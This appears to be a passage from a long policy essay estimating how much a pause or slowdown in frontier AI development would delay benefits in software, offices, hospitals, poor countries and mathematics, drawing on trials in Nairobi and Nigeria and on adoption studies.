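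People who expect AI to spread much faster reply that AI agents, unlike electric motors, might redesign the workplace themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI that could join a company like a remote employee. Firms would need much less effort to put it to work than a chatbot, so they might adopt it before they had finished adapting to weaker models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that firms would adopt AI very quickly if it were like a human worker, since it could read all of a company's documents in minutes. He thinks people mistake a lack of capability for slow diffusion.

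How much a delay at the frontier postpones AI's benefits depends on which side of this disagreement is right. *Lizka's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, separates tasks that today's models can't do well enough from tasks that people are slow to automate for other reasons. A rough test is whether a firm would hire a competent person to do the task for the price of using the model. If it would, but doesn't use the model, the model is probably not good enough yet, and a delay at the frontier postpones the benefit. If the law or the firm's insurer requires a licensed human, a better model changes little.

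The cost of fitting a system to a particular workplace lies between these cases. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* draws on a 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. In one of their examples, a bakery with five bakers could save about $14,000 a year by automating the inspection of ingredients, far less than it would cost to build and maintain the system. A general model that needed no custom work could make the task worth automating, so here a better model would shorten the lag.

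Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it separately in each workplace, and privacy rules would limit how much of it developers could share. They say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. This caveat matters more than it did in 2025 because METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled. But faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that an agent can learn the unwritten habits of a hospital ward.

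Expert forecasts don't settle the matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper attributes the later date partly to the time needed for deployment. But respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. The 69-year gap therefore mostly shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

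### How a lag can change the pass-through

In each row of the next table, a model that can do some office task is due at the start of 2028 and arrives a year late. How long people wait for the benefit depends on what firms do in the meantime and on whether a model that is easier to adopt is coming.

| What happens | Delivery as planned | Delivery after the delay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
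| Firms are busy with older models until 2030 and then need three years for the new one | 2033 | 2033 | 0 |
| Firms need five years for each new model, starting on its release | 2033 | 2034 | 1 |
| Firms need eight years for the 2028 model but only three for an easier one due in 2030, and developers pause for a year | 2033 | 2034 | 1 |
| The same, but developers work at half speed from 2027 | 2033 | 2036 | 3 |

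In the last row, the 2028 model is one year away, so half speed delays it by a year. The easier model is three years away, so it arrives three years late, in 2033. Firms still benefit sooner by using the easier model than by struggling with the first one, but three years later than they would have without the slowdown.

The pass-through therefore exceeds 1 only if the easier model spreads faster than the first and the slowdown also delays it by longer. A single pause delays both models equally, so its pass-through is at most 1 in this example. Even under a long slowdown, the awkward model limits the damage, because firms would have learned to use it by 2037. The table does not account for firms that may put off adopting any model while they wait for a better one.

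### Software

Programmers have taken up AI faster than factory owners took up electricity. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a finding by Robbes and colleagues that 15–23% of mature open-source projects adopted coding agents within nine months of the tools' release. These agents can write and test code with little supervision.

Even so, adoption depends on people as well as tools. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. An engineer's odds of trying the company's Copilot CLI agent in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it. This may be because colleagues learn from one another, or because similar people work together.

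Estimates of how much AI helps programmers vary widely. An early experiment by GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, found that programmers finished a single exercise 55% faster. The largest field experiment later found about half that effect, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

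That result was measured with tools that are now old. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and found signs of a speed-up. But METR considers the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

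| Period | Source | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | METR's first trial | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025 | METR, original developers | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025 | METR, new developers | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |
| Early 2026 | Murphy-Hill and colleagues | 24% more finished code changes | 14.5% to 33.7% more |

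The Microsoft figure compares engineers who adopted agents in early January with an estimate of what they would have done without them. The gain lasted for the four months of the study. The figure counts merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody has accepted into its code. The count doesn't measure how valuable the changes were. The engineers also chose whether to use the agents.

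Programmers report larger gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, the median answers to different questions implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They thought they were working three times as fast. METR distrusts these numbers, partly because people in its first trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. It also checked the public work of two people who claimed gains of at least tenfold and found that both had exaggerated.

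None of these studies isolates the effect of a newer model, which a delay at the frontier would withhold. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) comes closest. In June 2026, a US export control order cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of solving real programming problems. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

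The users switched almost immediately. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of their pull requests that named a model while it was available, less than 1% during the suspension, and only 27% after access returned. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied developers who switched to newer models in 2026. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%.

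Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. If so, a short delay in frontier development means they finish only slightly less work. But the test could easily miss real benefits. Developers already merged about 95% of their pull requests, which left little room for improvement, and they nearly always approved their own. The study also didn't measure how much working time the better model saved, and it can't rule out a gain of several percent in weekly output.

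For routine software work, a delay of a few weeks probably has a pass-through near zero, because programmers are still getting more out of older models. A delay of a year or more has a higher pass-through. In about a year, METR's original developers went from being slower with AI to probably being faster, and better models are a likely reason, although the developers also had more practice. Programmers who already use agents can switch to a new model within days, so they would feel most of a long delay on tasks that no current model can do.

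Making programmers faster doesn't automatically improve the software other people use. *Vibe Coding* notes that by 2024 most developers expected to gain personally from AI, but organisations were already delivering software more slowly and less reliably. A bank whose programmers have the newest model may therefore still need to improve its reviews and testing before its customers get better software.

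### Offices

In offices, many people use AI, but only for a small share of their work. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, total productivity would have risen by 0.1–0.9%.

Use at work has grown since then, but not explosively. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys showing that 21% of American workers used AI for at least some of their work in late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. If the share kept growing by five percentage points a year, it would take almost six more years to reach half of all workers. Growth may well speed up, as it did for earlier technologies once they became common. The Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods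 or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025.

Better models do help people who already use them. Hua cites an experiment by Merali (2025) in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for consulting, data analysis and management tasks by about 8%. Someone who uses AI in 3.5% of their working hours would therefore lose about 0.3% of their working time if progress were delayed by a year. If they expanded their use of an existing model to 10% of their hours, and AI made them 25% more productive in those hours, their output would rise by about 1.6%, more than five times the loss from the delay.

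That favours a low pass-through in offices for a delay of a year or so. But the calculation leaves out tasks that people can't yet give to AI, and those matter most to Aschenbrenner and Patel. If the next model could do an accountant's whole job with little supervision, firms might expand its use much faster than they have expanded chatbot use. The surveys don't rule this out, since they describe how people used much weaker systems.

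### Hospitals

Hospitals have stronger reasons than most offices to adopt AI slowly. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor usually suspected an infection. A more capable model might have helped the developers notice this mistake, but hospitals would still have needed to test the tool on their own patients.

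Doctors use AI more readily for low-risk work such as transcribing notes. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024, though it may be much higher now. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models by 2025, mostly in radiology, as Ethan Zuckerman reported in *Prospect*. It also employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Even a hospital that adopts AI eagerly may reorganise slowly, or use it to examine more patients rather than to employ fewer doctors.

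Existing models are often good enough for note-taking and routine second opinions, so a delay at the frontier would make little difference to patients. But if a diagnostic tool needs a new capability, hospitals can't start testing it until that capability exists, so a delay at the frontier would delay the tool's use by about as long (a pass-through close to 1). The pass-through would be lower if hospitals were short of staff to run the tests and had a queue of older tools to test first.

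### Poor countries

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one in ten people did.

Many of these places lack more basic things than AI, such as internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025. A farmer without a connection can't use the current model or the next one, so a year's delay in frontier development makes no difference to them until a network reaches their village.

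People who are already online can lose more from a delay. A farmer whose language current models handle badly may have to wait for a better model to get advice on crop diseases. Developers also often use what they learn from their largest models to build small, cheap ones that run on a basic phone, so a delay at the frontier would probably delay those too. Developers could shorten the wait by working on cheaper models and neglected languages during the pause, but these users are poor and may not be their first priority.

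## What existing models could already deliver

When people have barely begun to use existing models, they may lose little from a delay to the next one. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) argues that the world should track this capability overhang, the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them.

Part of this gap exists because people don't use what models can already do. Models may also have abilities that won't show until they get better tools or further training. Such hidden abilities are probably rarer than in 2023, because developers now put far more effort into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, so more abilities may remain hidden in work that is harder to check.

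### Freezing the frontier

A thought experiment in Guthmann's forum post helps isolate the overhang. Suppose developers stop training more capable models today and publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the best ones, so that anyone with enough computers can run them. Each team can still spend about a hundredth of a model's original training compute per year on updating it. People can also build better software around the models, reorganise their companies and cut running costs. Chips that would have trained new models can run existing ones instead.

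| Promised benefit | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Advice in routine medical consultations | Arrives as clinics adopt it |
| After-school tutoring | Arrives where pupils have computers and a connection |
| Diagnosis of rare and difficult diseases | Arrives if hospital trials confirm the simulations |
| Good models for people who can pay very little | Keep improving until they catch up with the frozen frontier |
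| Solutions to famous mathematical problems | Continue for a while, then slow down as the ones within reach run out |
| Large software projects without supervision | Arrive only in part |
| Tenfold faster discovery in biology | Stops, unless existing models turn out to be enough |

The last row contains most of what Amodei hopes for in medicine, so a permanent freeze would be a heavy loss even if all the benefits in the rows above arrived. For a freeze of a year or two, those other rows matter more.

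The result also depends on what counts as an update. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and a successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the two share the same base and differ mainly in later training, for which Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. So Moonshot gained about a month on competitors that were also improving, without training a new base model. A freeze that allowed upgrades of this size would still allow a good deal of progress, but one that held every team to a hundredth of the training compute might not.

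If developers are allowed to release models they have already trained, users will keep getting better models for some months after training stops.

### Clinical advice in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually has no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its patient record system. As the officer types, a language model checks the notes and displays a red alert if the diagnosis or treatment looks harmful.

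*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run between April and July 2025. The researchers gave an AI decision support tool to 52 officers, left 51 without it, and compared outcomes for 9,347 patients over the next 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the tool may have made no difference.

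The tool clearly improved the officers' notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. The odds for the treatment plan rose by about as much. The model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, which is the best estimate, Penda paid $8 in model fees for each one prevented, not counting the cost of building the tool and training staff.

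One reason better notes did so little for patients is that officers often didn't act on the advice. The experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the model's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 20% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision to follow or depart from the advice was unjustified.

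A better model could have improved at most the remaining 8% of these alerts, whereas officers did not fully follow four out of five. A better model might also have caught mistakes for which the tool raised no alert, which the review doesn't cover. But better models already existed. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, and OpenAI reports that a later model, o3, scored twice as high on its own test of medical conversations. Even during a freeze, Penda could have switched to a stronger existing model and worked on persuading its officers to follow the alerts.

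An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda suggests that encouraging officers to use the tool helps. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and Penda actively encouraged its use. Doctors who read the notes judged that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. One officer told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if the tool hadn't made her look again.

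The trial can't rule out modest benefits. Few patients in primary care die or go to hospital, so the researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on either. Penda's clinics have regular audits and fairly high standards, so the same tool might help more in a worse clinic, though it would be harder to introduce there.

### Tutoring in Nigeria

The evidence from schools is more encouraging, though it comes from a shorter programme. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, randomly assigned first-year senior secondary students in Edo State to an after-school English programme or to their normal routine. For six weeks, students in the programme used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers.

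The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 59% of it. The gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, was 0.31 standard deviations. This larger figure is a less useful guide to what students learned in school subjects, because they had practised using AI for six weeks.

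The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of more hours with a teacher in the room. This hardly matters to a ministry deciding whether to run the programme, but it does to anyone who wants to know how much a better model would add.

In a trial in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high school students practise mathematics with ordinary textbooks, a standard GPT-4 chatbot, or a version of the same model that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers. During practice, students with the standard chatbot did 48% better than those with textbooks, and students with the hints did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group, while those who had received hints did about as well as the textbook group.

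Both versions used the same model, and a few pages of instructions determined whether it harmed students. Teachers and programmers could keep making such improvements throughout a freeze. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and few schools have properly tested even that model.

### Difficult diagnoses

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, argue about the possible causes and settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* that compared the system with generalist physicians:

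| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

The physicians in the first row could consult reference works, but they were generalists. Hospitals normally send such cases to specialists, whom Microsoft didn't test. The second row is more relevant to most patients, and the lead there is smaller but still large. In both rows the patients existed only as written records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Penda's experience is a reason to wait for the hospital study Microsoft is planning with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

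These results support both sides of the argument about delay. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reported that most of the gain in accuracy came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's panel added to it. In an early version of the study from June 2025, GPT-4o alone solved about half of the hard cases, and o3 alone solved nearly 79%. If developers had stopped improving frontier models after GPT-4o, hospitals would now have a much weaker tool to test.

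But in the same early version, the full system had already reached 80% accuracy with o3. Sixteen months later, Microsoft was still preparing to try it in a hospital. The best models in the final study were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra. A freeze in late 2026 would therefore not delay this benefit, unless the hospital study shows that existing models aren't good enough.

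### Proofs, algorithms and code

Mathematics is the clearest case of a benefit that needed the newest models and arrived almost as soon as they did. In early December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

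On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from a model it had not made public. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. The model solved the problem completely in 63% of the 372 results and solved special cases in another 27%. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per released result.

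Several of the papers are dated 23 September, so the public got them within two weeks. A proof needs no clinical trial or factory, and everyone can read it even if the company doesn't release the model that wrote it. Mathematicians resolved at most four problems on the list in any earlier year. The recent rate is 64 a year, so the formula for work that people would have done anyway gives a pass-through of at least 1 − 4/64, or about 0.94.

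At that rate, the other 68 problems on the list would run out in about a year. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns that good open problems are becoming scarce. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything.

Proofs may not be what people were promised, though. Those who say that delay leads to deaths have cures in mind. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who called the day of the October release one of the biggest in mathematical history, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will be useful once people understand them, but at the time almost nobody understood any of the proofs.

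One of the October results is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Phones and medical scanners compute it constantly. For a billion data points, the formula for the number of steps gives a reduction of less than one part in a trillion. Seven weeks later OpenAI had a far better method, as Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). For the same number of points, its formula gives about a fifth as many steps as the old one. Such formulas leave out constant factors, which can be so large that the old method remains faster on real computers.

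Some algorithms are useful immediately. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, had found a way to schedule computing jobs that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Pure mathematics usually takes much longer to benefit people outside the field. In 1917 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon worked out how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines through it, as a CT scanner does. Doctors first scanned a patient in 1971. Allan Cormack, who shared the Nobel Prize for the scanner, had derived the mathematics again in the early 1960s without knowing of Radon's paper, so publishing that paper a year later would not have delayed the scans.

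So the pass-through is near 1 for the proofs and may be far lower for whatever people build on them. The latter could rise if AI models also take over understanding and applying the proofs. If development froze, mathematicians would still have hundreds of new papers to study and existing models to help.

In programming, the newest models bring benefits quickly but still fail often. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the failed changes are still useful, because programmers can often repair one that is nearly right. But a freeze would halt progress on the other half of these tasks, except where better tools could make up for the model's weaknesses.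 Hua's study doesn't contradict this, since developers probably gave the newer model few such tasks.

### How cheap models depend on the frontier

The overhang of unused capability exists only because developers kept advancing the frontier. In 2021, no clinic in Nairobi could have bought GPT-4o's advice at any price. If developers had frozen the frontier then because people had barely begun to use existing models, neither Penda's trial nor the one in Nigeria could have taken place. Someone who objects to a pause on behalf of the poor can argue that today's cheap models were built on earlier frontier models, so a pause now would deprive poor people of the cheap models they would otherwise have in a few years.

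Weaker models often descend directly from stronger ones through *distillation*, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

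Raschka measures how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were between two and six months behind at launch. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

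Suppose that open-weight models stay three months behind and that all frontier development stops for the whole of 2027:

| Level of capability | Open-weight model without the pause | Open-weight model with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached at the frontier in November 2026 | February 2027 | February 2027 | none |
| Due at the frontier in February 2027 | May 2027 | May 2028 | 1 year |

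Users of open-weight models would notice nothing until the end of March 2027, because the developers of those models would still be catching up to the frontier. After that, each further improvement would reach users a full year later than it would have without the pause. A fixed lag behind the frontier changes when the delay starts for users, but not its length. If a school can afford only models that are two years behind the frontier, the pause would reach it in 2029 and still set it back by a year.

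This assumes that the followers stop when the leaders do. If only American companies paused, and Chinese developers could make progress without models to distil, the Chinese developers would catch up in about three months and then move ahead. Users would get the next capability from a different company, well under a year late. If distillation is as important as the American official believes, the Chinese developers would slow down soon after catching up.

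Falling prices work differently, because engineers can keep cutting costs while frontier development is paused. Suppose a school can afford ten cents for a tutoring session that costs $1.60 today. If prices halve every six months, as Kording and Marinescu's figures suggest, the session will reach that price in two years. Now suppose that prices halve only once during a one-year pause, instead of twice, because some of the savings would have come from new frontier models. The school then gets its tutor six months late, so the pass-through is one half. It would be zero if prices kept falling at their usual rate and one if they stopped falling.

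Nobody has measured how much of the fall in prices depends on new frontier models. Current products suggest that engineers can still find plenty of savings. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

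Free weights don't make a model free to run, either. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than any phone or ordinary office computer can load. Somebody would have to distil such a model into a small one before a village school could run it offline. Engineers could do much of that work during a pause, but only up to the level of the best model they had to distil from.

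### How much work could today's models take on?

In May 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI could automate white-collar work within about five years even if algorithms stopped improving. They said that existing training methods work on almost any task for which developers can collect enough examples and feedback, and that white-collar work is so valuable that companies would pay to collect this data for one job after another.

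Patel disagreed in an essay the following month, writing that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. He had spent many hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast and found them mediocre at it, mainly because they didn't improve with practice. A human assistant makes mistakes in the first week but learns what the boss likes and is far more useful after six months. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a method that wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

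The two sides imagined somewhat different freezes. Douglas and Bricken assumed that algorithms would stop improving but companies would keep collecting data and training on it. Guthmann's freeze allows only a hundredth of the original training compute, which is far too little for that, so their forecast is too optimistic under Guthmann's freeze. Patel's figure counts only jobs that disappear, so it would leave out the benefit to clients if a model saved every accountant a day a week without eliminating any accounting jobs.

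Both also spoke about the models of spring 2025, and a freeze today would preserve much better ones. Moonshot's upgrade of K3 gives Douglas and Bricken some support, because the company improved an existing model by training it on hundreds of kinds of work at once. They could also answer Patel's objection by pointing out that K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at a time, enough for years of an assistant's notes. He would reply that longer notes still don't replace practice, just as a saxophone pupil can't learn to play by reading an earlier pupil's notes.

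Reliability is another obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that small errors add up over long tasks and make people unwilling to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%.

A better model could raise reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%, but so could a good check on the current model's work. If a test catches nine out of ten errors and the model then tries again, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Programmers have such tests, as do mathematicians who use proof checkers, and accountants can at least make sure that the books balance. No equivalent exists for drafting a difficult letter to a client or deciding which patient to see first, so a freeze would leave the model about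 as unreliable at those tasks as it is now.

Patel is the most sceptical of the three about today's models, but his view implies that a pause in frontier development would delay the benefits more. If Douglas and Bricken are right, companies could spend most of a short pause applying existing methods to one occupation after another, and would have little use for a better model in the meantime. If Patel is right that models must first learn on the job as people do, most of the benefits in office work won't arrive until somebody works out how to make that possible, and a pause that stopped this research would delay them by its full length.

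## How the pace itself changes the delivery date

So far, L, the time taken by the remaining steps in the delivery formula, has not depended on how quickly the frontier moves. But the pace of AI development can change L. If a one-year delay at the frontier shortens the remaining steps by more than a year, people get the benefit sooner and the pass-through is negative. If the delay lengthens those steps, the pass-through can rise above 1.

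### Waiting for a better model

A firm that expects much better AI next year has a reason not to install today's. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy a full system now, run a small pilot to learn from, or wait. The firm can't recover the cost of deploying, and a system built around today's AI gains only part of any later improvement.

If deploying AI teaches a firm nothing, faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now when the chance that deploying later will pay exceeds the share of the improvement that today's system would capture. If deploying does build the firm's skill at using AI, the comparison changes: the chance is multiplied by the firm's present skill, and the share by the skill it would have after deploying now.

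In a simplified three-year example, a system built on today's model does work worth $1 million a year, and one built on the next model does work worth $3 million. Either costs $1.5 million to install. Once the next model is out, a system installed now would capture 20% of the improvement, so its work would be worth $1.4 million a year.

| The firm's choice | Net gain if the next model comes in year 2 | Net gain if it comes in year 3 |
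|---|---|---|
| Install now and keep the system | $2.3 million | $1.9 million |
| Install now, then pay to install the next model | $4.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Wait for the next model | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

If the next model comes in year 2, the firm waits for it and customers get nothing in year 1. If a pause delays that model until year 3, the firm installs today's model right away, and customers start getting help a year sooner. But they get less help overall, because the system does $5 million worth of work over the three years instead of $6 million. If today's system could capture 80% of the improvement, the firm would install it now in either case.

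So waiting can make the pass-through negative for the first benefit even when a pause would leave people worse off in total. In Tewari's model, faster progress never makes the firm worse off, because it never lowers the value of any option. It can also lead to more experiments. Under Tewari's formulas and baseline values, a firm whose system captures 70% of later improvements deploys fully if it expects the frontier to rise from 1 to 1.8, but only runs a pilot if it expects a rise to 2.4.

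The model is theoretical, its numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. He does cite one relevant measurement by Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute the cuts to uncertainty, which makes waiting more valuable. If they are right, a pause with no clear end could give firms a new reason to wait.

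AI developers also have trouble keeping up with their own models. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that pacing would help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that new models create. Users would benefit if developers spent that time on better products, but Thompson's argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect.

### Chips for training and chips for users

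Developers need chips both to build new models and to run existing ones for users, so slower training could leave more computing power for users. How much more depends on the present split between the two, which developers don't regularly publish. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving users. More recent figures give only totals. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

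In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures and then shift computing power away from capability research. In their example, which uses made-up percentages, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%.

Customers in this example would get 2.7 times as much computing power, but supply is already growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measures the capacity to run AI agents. At that rate of growth, customers would get the same increase in about eight months anyway. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Users would therefore get more access to existing models sooner but wait longer for much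 better ones.

Some users would certainly use the extra capacity. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. But more chips wouldn't help everyone. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for example, the main problem was that clinical officers didn't follow the model's advice.

Slower training doesn't automatically free chips for users, either. While Anthropic puts off its pretraining run by six weeks, its research continues, so the idle chips could go to experiments. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that companies could easily game limits on computing power for research. Over several years, a slowdown could leave users with fewer chips, because companies buy them partly to train better models. Researchers have measured the growth in supply and demand, but whether a slowdown would give users more computing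 power is still debated.

### Accidents and backlash

Rao's slogan that slow AI is smooth and therefore fast adapts a military saying about how people who hurry fumble and lose more time than they save. By the same reasoning, pacing AI development would bring benefits sooner if it prevented a mishap that would cause a longer delay. Leicht makes a political version of the argument, that policymakers alarmed by the speed of AI may respond with a crackdown close to nationalisation, so pacing "could turn out to be decent 'accelerationist' policy". Neither offers data, but people blame accidents for long delays in other technologies.

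In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. The FDA found that the researchers had treated him even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and that they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. In January 2000, the agency stopped all trials at the university's gene therapy institute.

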